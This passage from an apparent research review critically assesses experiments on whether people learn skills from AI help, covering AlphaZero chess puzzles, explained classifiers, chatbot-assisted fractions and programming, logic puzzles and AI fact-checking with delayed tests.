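| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
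| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's position. After studying the calculations, he called the idea clever. He had found none of AlphaZero's moves in earlier puzzles based on the same pattern, but he later found them in two of four new ones.

All four players improved, but the percentages are based on very few puzzles. Grandmasters 1 to 3 attempted 12 in each test and grandmaster 4 attempted 16, so together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The study had no control group. The later puzzles may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may have varied. The players may also have realised after the first round that the expected answer was often a quiet, unnatural-looking move, which would help them with any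 pattern. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's calculations for unrelated positions before taking the same final test. If the first group improved more than the second, that would be much better evidence that the players had learned the patterns.

The test counts a grandmaster's move as correct only if it matches AlphaZero's. AlphaZero is so strong that its move is probably good, but another move may be equally good. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something else. The test therefore measures partly how well they play and partly how well they predict AlphaZero.

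### Learning the task or learning the AI

Many teaching experiments test only whether people can predict the AI's decisions. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that chooses explanations to suit what each person already knows. The person first labels some images, and the system uses these labels to estimate how well they use each of several visual concepts, such as colour or shape. It then shows them images with heat maps, favouring images on which it expects them to disagree with the classifier. In an experiment with 100 people, this method improved predictions of the classifier's decisions significantly more than an earlier method that treats everyone alike.

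This system always counts the classifier's answer as correct. If the classifier mistakes a crested auklet for a least auklet and the person recognises the bird, the system treats the person's answer as an error to correct. By Chen and colleagues' definitions, the system teaches g, the AI's answer, whereas the bird experiment by Goyal and colleagues tested f, the true answer.

The two kinds of test can give similar scores to people with very different knowledge. The classifier in that bird experiment correctly identified 79.4% of its test images. An expert who always names the right species but knows nothing about the classifier would predict its answer correctly 79.4% of the time. Someone who could predict every one of the classifier's answers, and believed them all, would also name the right species 79.4% of the time. These two people would answer differently only on images the classifier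 gets wrong, so a researcher can distinguish them by including enough of those images and asking both what the bird is and what the AI will call it.

Asking people to predict what the AI will do is the right test when they have to work alongside it. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught people how two simulated robots choose their routes across a grid. Each robot weighs costs against rewards. One has to deliver a package and will go around mud if the detour is short enough. Yellow squares stood for the mud, so that participants had to learn the robot's trade-offs and could not rely on what they knew about real vehicles.

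Participants watched the robots take their best routes and then predicted routes on new grids. Those who were wrong saw the right route next to their own. One group only made predictions, and another also explained them in writing. A third group saw a wrong route based on a common misconception, explained the mistake and then corrected it. Studies of mathematics teaching have found that explaining and correcting mistakes in this way helps pupils remember more in the long run.

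Thirty-nine people took a test straight afterwards, and 30 of them took a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The groups did not differ significantly on either test, and the results supported none of the six hypotheses. Narayan nevertheless suggests that explaining and correcting errors improve retention, because both groups that gave explanations got more routes right on the second test than on the first, while the other group got fewer right. That difference was not significant either (p = .590). Five of the 13 people in the group that explained its own predictions dropped out, leaving eight, so the trend justifies little more than a larger study. Some participants also wrote very short or nonsensical explanations, and they probably learned little from the exercise.

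### What deserves the credit

Someone who improves after studying explained cases may have learned from the correct answers, the feedback on their guesses, the choice of examples or the extra time spent looking. The retina experiment by Mac Aodha and colleagues separates some of these. Learners who saw random images with labels scored 51%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Labelled practice may therefore account for about 18 points, although there was no untaught group to confirm that people would otherwise have guessed. Adding heat maps raised the score to 63%, and also selecting the images raised it to 72%.

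Selected images and heat maps each added less when the other was present. Selected images added nearly 14 points when learners saw only labels, but 10 when they also saw heat maps. Heat maps added 12 points to random images and 8 to selected ones. This is likely because both help learners notice the same features. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the selection algorithm for the group with heat maps also considered how clear each heat map was, so it chose different images.

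Bad examples can cancel the benefit of an explanation. Learners of Chinese characters did worst when they had both heat maps and selected images. The algorithm had shown them an unusual version of one character as the fourth image, and most of them guessed wrong. The researchers then had people judge which characters looked alike, and they rated the clarity of the heat maps by hand. When they used these judgments and ratings to select images, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%, a larger gain than heat maps produced in any of the comparisons.

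Most of these experiments gave correct answers to every group, so they show what an explanation adds to the answer but not what it would teach on its own. In the architecture experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, people who saw only correct labels improved as much as those who also read correct explanations. Explanations may also have added little in the merging task because everyone saw the correct order after each answer.

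None of these experiments separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of extra study time. Mac Aodha and colleagues made everyone wait at least two seconds after the feedback, but a heat map that flashes on and off may hold people's attention for longer. Das and Chernova gave every group the same number of games but didn't equalize the time spent on them. People who read a reason before moving may think longer about the position, which could explain some of their progress. Study time also matters in practical uses, such as training doctors on AI-annotated cases, because trainees could instead spend the same time on more cases without annotations.

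A researcher could address this by adding a third group that studies the same cases for the same time, but with uninformative explanations. For images, these could be heat maps that highlight an irrelevant area, provided they do not mislead people about what to look for. For chess, they could be sentences that describe the recommended move without giving a reason. If this group learned as much as the group with real explanations, the benefit would come from looking longer or more carefully. If it learned only as much as people who saw labels alone, the benefit would come from the content of the explanations.

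## Experiments that remove a chat assistant or on-demand help

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers decided what help each participant saw. With a chatbot, or a button that reveals part of an answer, participants make much of that decision themselves. Ana might ask a chatbot why nuts are high in fat, while Ben pastes in the question and copies the reply, so they get very different practice from the same AI. A chatbot can also solve an entire multi-step problem, which lets Ben avoid far more thinking than he could by copying a choice between two meals.

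Researchers can randomize only who has access to a chat assistant or on-demand help, as in Contractor and Reyes's experiment. Comparing people with and without access therefore averages over all the ways people chose to use the help.

### Fractions and reading questions after the chatbot disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 online participants in total. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (5/6 − 1/3) ÷ 2/5. One group had a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, for the first 12 problems, then lost it for the last three. The researchers had given the chatbot every solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right answer at once. Participants knew the chatbot would be missing for some problems, but not which ones.

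The comparison group did the same 15 problems without help. People in both groups saw the correct solution after a mistake and could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on how many answers they got right.

The second trial added a pre-test of three easy fractions. The third used reading questions, most of which asked how the author of one short text would respond to a second text. Sessions lasted about 13 to 15 minutes, including the unaided problems. The table shows how people did on the final three problems. In each pair of results, the group that had used the AI is listed first.

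| | Fractions, first trial | Fractions, second trial | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Problems with AI before the test | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Solved on the test (AI group, comparison group) | 57%, 74% | 71%, 77% | 76%, 89% |
| Skipped on the test (AI group, comparison group) | 20%, 11% | 10%, 7% | 8%, 1% |

People who had used the AI solved significantly fewer of the final problems in all three trials, by 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. They also skipped more problems, although the difference in skipping was not statistically significant in the second trial (p = .239).

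The first trial has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this threshold by copying. As a result, the comparison group lost 43 of its 163 members, while the AI group lost only 6 of 191. If the AI group had started with the same share of weak participants, about 44 weak participants would have remained in it after the exclusions. In the extreme case where those 44 solved none of the test problems, the other 141 would have averaged about 75%, and the gap between the groups would disappear.

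The second trial used the pre-test to decide whom to exclude, and the two groups lost similar shares of participants (11.7% and 12.9%). The gap was a much smaller 6 percentage points, but it also appeared among people who had solved all three pre-test problems (78% against 85%). In the reading trial, the gap remained after the researchers dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size.

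In both trials, the fraction test also reused a practice problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, as one of its three questions. People in the comparison group had worked it out for themselves, while many in the AI group had probably copied the answer. In the second trial, an 18-point difference on that question alone would produce the whole 6-point gap. The reading test used new texts, so it does not have this flaw.

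### Less learning, less effort or a reaction to losing help

People may have solved fewer problems because they had learned less, because they tried less hard, or because losing the AI frustrated them. Liu and colleagues emphasise effort, and treat skipping as a measure of persistence that does not depend on ability, since there was no penalty for a wrong answer. But people are also more likely to skip a problem they don't know how to solve, so those who have learned less may skip more.

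Skipping can directly explain only part of the gap. The AI group skipped 9 percentage points more of the problems in the first trial, 3 points more in the second and 7 points more in the reading trial. Even if they had solved all the extra problems they skipped, gaps of about 8, 3 and 6 points would remain. The remaining gaps could reflect weaker skills or careless answers, since people can stop trying without pressing the skip button.

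Less learning is unlikely to be the main reason for the 13-point gap in the reading trial. The comparison group had practised without help on just five more questions, and adults are unlikely to become much better readers in a few minutes. The gap looks more like a difference in effort or mood. With fractions, a few minutes of practice could plausibly remind people of a method they had half forgotten, so learning may have played a larger part.

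To check whether people were just reacting to a change on the screen, Liu and colleagues also gave the comparison group a sidebar in the last two trials and removed it before the test. For fractions, it showed the pre-test solutions, which people had already seen, and for reading, it gave general tips. This rules out the loss of a panel as the explanation, but losing a few tips is much less annoying than losing a tool that can give every answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's idea of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder afterwards. If so, the drop might fade once people get used to working alone, but three problems are too few to show whether it does.

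A researcher could separate less learning from less effort by testing some people on a different skill. If using an AI for fractions also lowers people's scores on reading questions, they are probably trying less hard, because practicing fractions shouldn't improve reading. If only the fraction scores fall, it becomes more likely that they learned less. Paying for correct answers would also help, as would testing people the next day, when any irritation at losing the AI should have passed.

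Because the comparison group practised too, these trials do not show that the AI made anyone worse at fractions than before. People who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the second trial's test than on its pre-test, but the pre-test had only one-step problems, while two of the three test problems took more steps.

### School mathematics and an unfamiliar programming library

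Bad moods are a less likely explanation when the help lasts more than one short session. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. Some practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some with GPT Tutor, which gave hints and had instructions meant to protect learning, and others without AI. Both chatbots used GPT-4.

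During practice, students with GPT Base got grades 48% higher than students without AI, and students with GPT Tutor got grades 127% higher. When the AI was no longer available, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had never had AI. These are relative differences, so if students without AI averaged 50 marks out of 100, a 17% reduction would mean 41.5.

GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, so the way a chatbot helps can change its effect on later work. But its users did far better during practice and had no comparable benefit afterwards. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch". Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students who had used AI were too optimistic about their learning, so their own answers about whether the chatbot had taught them anything would have been misleading.

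Learning is easier to isolate when nobody knows the material beforehand. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who regularly program in Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks and were told to work as fast as possible. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI, which covered concepts, reading code and finding errors.

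The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or 0.738 standard deviations (p = .010). Shen and Tamkin call this a difference of 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. A summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group, but its chart shows about 65% for the other group, which fits the 4.15-point difference better.

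The AI did not save a statistically significant amount of time on average (p = .391), partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. But it did help people finish. Everyone who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Less learning is a more convincing explanation here than in the fraction trials. Participants must have learned most of what they knew specifically about Trio during the session, and both groups found the quiz about equally difficult. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors while programming and had to fix them alone, which is a plausible way to learn that skill. However, Shen and Tamkin had not planned this part of the analysis in advance.

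The quiz had no code-writing questions, so it measured what people understood about Trio but not how well they could program with it. Shen and Tamkin left such questions out to avoid penalising small mistakes in syntax, which a programmer can easily look up.

Shen and Tamkin also had unusually good evidence that participants followed the rules. In two pilot studies, about 35% and 25% of participants in the no-AI group used AI anyway. Shen and Tamkin then switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use other tools and required answers as fractions to discourage calculator use. They do not report recording screens, so secret AI use could have biased their results in either direction.

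### When people choose how much help to use

Both papers also compare people within the AI group. In the second fraction trial, the 61% who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 12% who said they had not used the AI solved 89%. The comparison group solved 77%. These figures alone do not establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints does not.

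The results for people who ignored the AI show what is wrong with this comparison. They practised without help, just like the comparison group, yet solved 12 percentage points more of the problems. Ignoring an AI cannot have taught them more than not having one, so they were probably more determined or better at fractions. The pre-test found no significant differences, but its three easy problems could not measure everything that matters, such as whether people enjoy a challenge.

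Random assignment implies that the comparison group contained similar people. Suppose that 12% of its members would also have ignored an AI, and that they also solved 89%. The others must then have averaged about 75% for the whole group to reach 77%. People who used the AI averaged 68%, which is about 7 points below similar people without access and 9 points below the whole comparison group. We cannot make the same correction for hints, because we do not know which members of the comparison group would have asked for them.

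Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI users and sorted them into six patterns. Four people who let the AI write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. Two who had the AI write the code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. The last two patterns may help people learn, but people who ask conceptual questions while trying to finish quickly may already care more about understanding.

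Four people who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code had the lowest quiz scores, averaging 24%. They may have learned little because they left the errors to the AI, or they may have asked for so much help because they were already struggling.

Bastani and colleagues avoided both problems when they compared GPT Base with GPT Tutor, because the students did not choose their chatbot. Their result is therefore better evidence that the kind of help matters than any comparison between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

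### Logic puzzles with help on request

Two experiments at the University of California, Irvine, show the difference between assigned and chosen help especially clearly. In each puzzle, participants used a list of clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with any help their group received, then alone again for about 8 minutes. The simulated AI was always right, but participants lost a fraction of a point for using its help. Everyone saw the correct order after each puzzle.

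The first experiment in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) varied how much the AI revealed. Two groups could ask the AI for help once per puzzle. It showed one group the positions of three objects and the other group the position of one. A third group had no AI. The analysis covers 132 people.

The researchers called people heavy users if they asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, and light users if they asked less often. They matched each user with someone who had never asked for help but had been about as fast and accurate at the start. On the final puzzles, the 24 heavy users placed fewer objects correctly than their matches (4.15 against 4.99 out of 6) and took longer (116 seconds against 78). The 36 light users took about as long as their matches and placed slightly more objects correctly (4.95 against 4.61, p =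 .08).

Matching on initial performance makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't account for motivation, tiredness or anything else that might lead someone to press the button. The pool of possible matches also included about 30 people who could have asked for help but never did, and who may have been unusually keen on puzzles. With so few people, chance also affects the results. The heavy users' matches did better than the light users' matches, which is surprising if, as the paper suggests, weaker participants tended to use the AI more.

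The amount of information is a safer comparison because the researchers assigned it at random. People who could reveal three objects placed more objects correctly per minute than the no-AI group while the AI was available (p < .10), and about as many afterwards. People who could reveal one object did no better than the no-AI group with the AI and somewhat worse afterwards (p = .08). The evidence for both differences is weak.

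The more complete help did not do more harm. Wu and colleagues suggest that revealing a single object interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier, since the clues sometimes already gave that object's position. Revealing three objects still left part of the puzzle to solve, whereas the chatbot in the fraction trials could provide the entire answer.

In the three-object group, the AI may have helped stronger participants and hurt weaker ones, which the group's average would not show. Among people who started above the median, those with this help finished at 5.19 correct objects per minute, compared with 4.82 for those without AI. Among people who started below the median, those with this help finished at 2.63, compared with 3.36 for those without AI. The help may therefore have widened the gap between strong and weak participants. However, the published tests compare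 strong with weak participants within each group, not the size of the gap with and without AI.

The second experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) varied how many points participants lost for each request to the AI. Each request revealed one object and deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another. A third group had no AI. Participants with AI could still choose when to ask, but the randomly assigned deduction pushed them towards more or less use. Any later difference between the two AI groups therefore comes from the deduction rather than from who likes asking for help.

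People requested help about twice as often when it was cheap (6.67 requests on average, against 3.33 when it was expensive). From the first unaided phase to the last, they gained 1.32 correct objects per minute with cheap help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.95 with no AI. This order is consistent with AI use reducing learning, but the difference between cheap help and no AI reached only p < .10 in a one-sided test, as did the difference in requests. All three groups were about equally accurate in the end, and the cheap-help group was slower.

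Among the 124 participants, those who spent more of the 20 minutes working on puzzles before asking for help improved slightly more, but the number of requests did not predict improvement. A person who asked often but thought first could thus apparently learn as much as someone who rarely asked. Wu and colleagues describe the link between thinking time and improvement as an association, because people chose how long to think.

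Researchers can also remove on-demand help. A chess-training study compared students who could ask an AI for help at any time with students who got help only when the program decided to give it. According to INSEAD Knowledge, students with on-demand help asked for it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by week 12. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that students knew overuse would hurt their learning but asked for help anyway, and that the difference between the groups persisted weeks after training. Warning people about overuse may therefore do little to prevent it.

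### Trials that found no effect or an improvement

People who lose access to an AI do not always do worse than those who never had it. In *Learning with AI Assistance*, Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which players intercept moving targets worth different numbers of points before they escape. The researchers varied when an AI suggested the best actions, and found that this assistance neither harmed nor improved learning. Players did not have to ask for the suggestions and still had to carry out each action themselves, so the game may have kept them practising in a way that a chatbot that gives complete solutions does not.

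A chat assistant can also raise scores without a clear effect on later work. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who played a game with an assistant finished with more discs than people who played alone (27 versus 22 out of 64), but they had no reliable advantage in rounds without the assistant.

In some trials, AI help improved later unaided work. *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) had people practise writing cover letters. Those who practised with an AI tool improved more than those who practised alone, although they spent less time and typed less. In a second experiment, those who practised with AI again did better than those who practised alone, but no better than people who only saw an AI-written letter they could not edit. The benefit seems to have come from seeing a good example, so interacting with the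 AI may have added nothing.

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, and no help in a mathematics trial with 274 people. Average gains were 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% with no help. Gains with the tutors' help did not differ significantly from gains with ChatGPT's. The researchers had ChatGPT write worked solutions as teaching material, so the trial does not show what people would learn if they could ask a chatbot for anything they wanted.

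*When AI Tutors Speak* (2026), a field experiment by Yang, Van Alstyne and Dellarocas listed in Stanford SCALE's catalogue of education research, tested a structured AI tutor. Students who got the tutor gained 6.63 points more on a 55-point test than a holdout group without that tutor. The result is promising, but the comparison may combine the benefit of the AI with the benefit of any extra practice it led students to do.

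These trials may also disagree partly because their comparison groups got different feedback. In the fraction and puzzle experiments, people working alone saw the correct answer whenever they made a mistake, and programmers working alone got error messages. This feedback gave them a good way to learn, which people with the AI could avoid. Someone who practises cover letters alone can repeat the same mistakes without finding out, so even one good example may teach them something. A trial could test this by randomly varying both whether people have an AI and whether they get feedback when they work alone. If the idea is right, the AI should compare less favourably with practice that includes feedback than with practice that doesn't.

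## Tests given days or weeks later

Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of taking the chatbot away, and Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after the programming tasks. Tests this early can mislead in both directions. People may do well because they still remember the AI's explanation, but forget it by the next day. They may do badly because they are tired, or annoyed at losing the AI, and improve after a break.

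An early test can rank two methods in the wrong order. Suppose one group reads an AI's facts about food, and another has to recall the same facts from memory. On an immediate test, the readers might score 80% and the others 75%. A week later, the readers might score 55% and the others 65%. These numbers are invented, but Trattner cites research showing that practice in recalling information can feel harder at the time and still improve later performance. His formula for the effect of practice therefore specifies the delay before the test.

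### Remembering an old case and judging a new one

It also matters whether the later test repeats old cases or contains new ones. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) uses "object-level learning" for remembering a correction and "metalearning" for being able to check an unfamiliar claim. Metalearning in this sense is a form of transfer.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which people explained why they believed a conspiracy theory, and a chatbot replied with evidence against their reasons. Belief in the theory fell by 22%, and the reduction lasted. In follow-up work, the effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without evidence. It remains unclear whether such conversations also make people better at judging theories they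 have not discussed.

Retesting people on the same claims can also bias their answers, because people tend to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before, whether or not it is true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Someone may therefore do worse on a false claim the second time because it is familiar. To interpret answers to repeated claims, a researcher needs a comparison group that has seen the claims equally often.

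### What remained of AI fact-checking after ten days

Churina and colleagues built Althea, a chatbot that helps people check claims, and used both repeated and new claims in their follow-up. In the first session, American adults judged whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it or was insufficient. One true claim was that the language app Duolingo had apologised for calling J.K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson. The median session lasted 14 minutes.

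The researchers randomly assigned 640 people to three groups. One group saw Althea's verdict at the start, along with evidence and sources. A second group explored the evidence in steps, for example by asking about the source or opposing arguments, and gave their own views along the way. A comparison group read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited another 321 people, who checked claims on their own with any websites or tools they liked.

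About ten days later, 601 of the 961 participants returned for a second session without Althea. The table shows how many returned and the percentage of correct answers.

| Group | Returned | First session | Repeated claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Althea's verdict with evidence | 70.6% | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Althea, step by step | 74.5% | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
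| Own search | 45.8% | 73.2% | Not tested | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 67.3% | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

Althea was very effective while people were using it, and almost equally so whether it gave the verdict at once or led them through the evidence. But the step-by-step version did not really withhold the answer. In one published conversation, a participant asks whether anyone has checked the Duolingo claim, and Althea replies that the fact-checking site Snopes rated it true.

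Ten days later, both AI groups were still 8 to 9 points more accurate than the news group on the repeated claims. This was about a third of their original advantage, so they seem to have remembered some of the corrections. Their confidence in their answers to these claims had dropped along with their accuracy and was now about the same as the news group's.

Among the people who returned, the news group's accuracy on the repeated claims fell from 58% to 49%. Forgetting can't explain the drop, because the group had received no help to forget. Carelessness is also unlikely, because the same people got 61% of the new claims right in the same session. Familiarity may have made false claims seem true, and six of the ten claims that Churina and colleagues list were false. A follow-up with only repeated claims and no news group would have made Althea's users appear to have retained even less than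 they did.

On the new claims, the AI groups did no better than people who had only read the news. This is the study's most reliable result, because the researchers assigned these three groups at random and gave them the same follow-up quiz. It does not rule out a small effect. The published tests imply a standard error of about 4 points, so the 95% interval for the step-by-step group runs from about 10 points below the news group to 5 points above it. Althea's users also had only about five conversations each, which gave them little chance to learn a general method.

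Churina and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step group kept its habit of examining several kinds of evidence, although the habit did not make the group more accurate. Their measure does not support the conclusion that the habit lasted. As they describe it, they calculated how much people's use of these strategies had changed since the first session and ignored the direction of the change. A large drop would therefore score the same as an equally large increase, and people who had kept the habit completely would score zero.

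### Why people who searched on their own did better

The people who had searched on their own got 77.1% of the new claims right, far more than any other group. Churina and colleagues see this as evidence that the help that most improves immediate accuracy is the least likely to teach people to check claims themselves. They cite research showing that people remember information better when they produce it than when they are given it. But this evidence comes entirely from the self-search group, which differed from the others in several ways besides not using Althea.

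The self-search group joined later, so participants were not randomly assigned to search alone or use Althea. The group resembled the other participants in age, gender, education and party preference, but may have differed in other ways. Churina and colleagues say that they used the same claims for this group, but the one self-search page they print is about a drug-enforcement story from September 2025 that is not among the ten claims they list. In the follow-up quiz, the self-search group judged five new claims, while everyone else judged those five and another five from the first session. The longer quiz may have been more tiring, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 16 points.

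Dropout is a more serious concern, because fewer than half of the self-search group returned. Those who returned had scored 75.8% in the first session and those who did not had scored 71.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Churina and colleagues also tested the pessimistic assumption that the group's low return rate had left it with too many strong participants. They removed the highest-scoring 32% to 39% of those who returned, depending on the comparison group. The rest averaged 63% to 67% on the new claims, still higher than the other groups, but not significantly. For the advantage to disappear completely, the people who did not return would have had to average only 43% to 48%. Dropout may therefore explain part of the advantage, but probably not all of it.

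The tools people could use during the follow-up matter more. In the first session, the self-search group could consult the whole web, while the news group had only unrelated articles. Churina and colleagues say that everyone judged the new claims without any tool. Yet they also describe self-search as "a baseline measured the same way twice", which could mean that this group searched the web both times. They neither print the follow-up instructions nor report checking whether people searched. People who spent the first session looking up claims may well do so again unless told not to.

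The scores fit this explanation. Among people who returned, the self-search group was 17.6 points ahead of the news group in the first session and 15.7 points ahead ten days later. If its members did not search the second time, then one short session of ordinary searching, with no teaching, had made them as accurate from memory as they had been with the web. A habit of looking things up would be a useful result of practice, but it is different from better unaided judgment.

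Churina and colleagues also calculate that the self-search group gained 10.2 points relative to the news group over the ten days. This figure compares the self-search group's results on new claims with the news group's results on repeated claims, where its score had fallen. On new claims, the news group scored 3.2 points higher than in its first session and the self-search group only 1.3 higher, so the self-search group's advantage did not grow.

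Some members of the self-search group may also have practised with ChatGPT. The researchers did not record which sources the group consulted, and in their separate interviews, people who checked claims on their own said they used search engines and, increasingly, chatbots.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to all four groups at the same time, give everyone the same quiz and let a random half of each group search the web during it. If people who had practised searching did better even without the web, they would have learned something about judging claims. If they did better only with it, they would have become more willing to search or more skilled at it.

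### A decline just after using a chatbot

Rani and colleagues followed people for a month, in three sessions two weeks apart. In each session, participants judged four news headlines with pictures, two real and two AI-generated. They then discussed the same four items with a chatbot, which tried to persuade them of the right answer in up to nine exchanges, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged four new items on their own. The analysis covers 67 of the 105 people who joined, because 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks.

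Using the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items people discussed with it. On the new items they judged right afterwards, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first (p < .001). Participants had used the chatbot just before each of these tests, so what Churina and colleagues describe as a decline in unassisted detection four weeks later did not follow a month without AI.

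The judgments at the start of the second and third sessions are closer to a delayed test, because people had by then gone two weeks without the study's chatbot. Compared with the start of the first session, accuracy was 3.4 points higher at the start of the second and 6.8 points lower at the start of the third, but neither difference was significant. These results show no sign that the conversations taught people to recognise fakes, and no clear evidence of lasting harm. The 95% interval for the third session runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so the data do not rule out a lasting decline as large as the one seen just after people used the chatbot.

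Rani and colleagues suggest that the sharper drop after using the chatbot reflects short-term dependence or tiredness. However, they had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so the chatbot may not have caused the drop. People may have lost interest by the third session, or the items may have become harder. Accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points from one session to the next, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. More convincing fakes in the last session would produce this pattern. If people had simply become more willing to call everything real, their accuracy on real items would probably have risen.

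Dropout might explain the self-search group's advantage, but the decline was not caused by people leaving between sessions, because the analysis follows the same 67 people throughout. But people who stay in a study for a month may react to a chatbot differently from those who leave, so the results may not apply to everyone who started.

The second and third sessions also each repeated two items from the session before it. These could have shown whether people remembered the chatbot's corrections, but the researchers left them out of their analysis to focus on new items.

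Participants' own impressions were a poor guide to what they had learned. Eighteen of the 67 at first doubted the chatbot but later gained confidence in it. One of them initially reported learning nothing from it, but four weeks later said it had taught them to compare sources. The group as a whole showed no improvement in unaided accuracy.

Rani and colleagues also used a language model to identify 21 strategies in the conversations. People whose chatbot had asked guiding questions were better at recognising new fakes afterwards (r = .29, p = .047). This fits the idea that people learn more when they have to think, but with so many strategies, a correlation this size could easily arise by chance. The chatbot also responded to what people wrote, so more thoughtful participants may have prompted it to ask more questions.

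### Recalling one's own program

A delayed test on past work can show what people remember without showing what they can do. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 59 computer science students up to 30 minutes to complete three short C programs. One group could use ChatGPT, and the other could use Google with its AI features switched off. Everyone then answered ten open questions about the tasks without seeing their code, and they answered the same questions again two days later.

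Among the 55 students analyzed, those with ChatGPT wrote better programs than those without it (89% against 69%) but did worse on the questions at the end of the session (41% against 53%). Two days later the question scores were 39% and 52%, so the gap stayed about the same.

Bergh and Vassar conclude that both groups forgot at the same rate. The study had too few students for a non-significant difference in forgetting (p = .391) to establish this. Answering the questions once may also have slowed forgetting in both groups. The students knew about the follow-up in advance, and some may have prepared for it.

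The questions mixed general programming concepts with details of the students' own solutions. One asked students to recall a line of code they had submitted. Immediately after the tasks, 85% of the students without AI recalled one accurately, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT. After two days, the figures were 65% and 45%. By then, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line even partly, compared with 4% of the group without AI.

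Recalling a line of code suggests that a student paid attention to it, and perhaps that she wrote it herself, but it does not show that she could write a different program. A beginner may remember a line without understanding it, and an experienced programmer may solve a similar problem at once even after forgetting the exact wording of yesterday's code. About half of the ChatGPT group pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the chatbot's solution, so the recall question partly measures who had written the code.

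The questions about general concepts are more relevant to skill, but the main comparison combines them with the questions about students' own code. Bergh and Vassar did not test students on these concepts before the tasks, so the scores include what they already knew. Giving students a new programming task without AI at the follow-up would have measured skill more directly.

The students with ChatGPT also spent less time on the tasks, an average of 16.4 minutes compared with 24.1 for those without it. Bergh and Vassar chose not to adjust for this difference because the AI had probably caused it. They therefore cannot tell whether the students without ChatGPT remembered more because they thought harder or because they spent longer on the material.

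Results from other delayed tests are less negative. Bergh and Vassar describe an earlier study of beginners learning Python in which AI help improved their programs but made no significant difference to their scores on tests given immediately afterward and a week later.

### Explained recommendations and lasting benefits

Delayed tests are especially rare for recommendations that come with explanations. Gajos and Mamykina, Buçinca and colleagues, and Spitzer and colleagues all tested people only in the session in which they used the AI, so it is unknown whether anything people learned would have lasted a week.

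Two fact-checking experiments included a delayed test after showing people verdicts with explanations. In the Althea experiment, people who had seen these verdicts were no better at judging new claims than people who had read unrelated news. The health-claims study that Trattner discusses compared two ways of presenting such verdicts, but it had no group without AI. Narayan retested people about a day after they had learned how robots choose their routes, but the retest measured knowledge of the AI and was too small to support firm conclusions. Delayed tests are uncommon in research on AI-assisted decisions because most studies last a single session.

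These studies found few lasting benefits, all of them narrow. Althea's users seem to have remembered some corrections, and Costello and colleagues' participants still believed less strongly in a conspiracy theory, but both results concern claims that people had already discussed with an AI. The lasting difference in the chess-training study was between two kinds of AI help, so it does not show that either is better than practice without AI.

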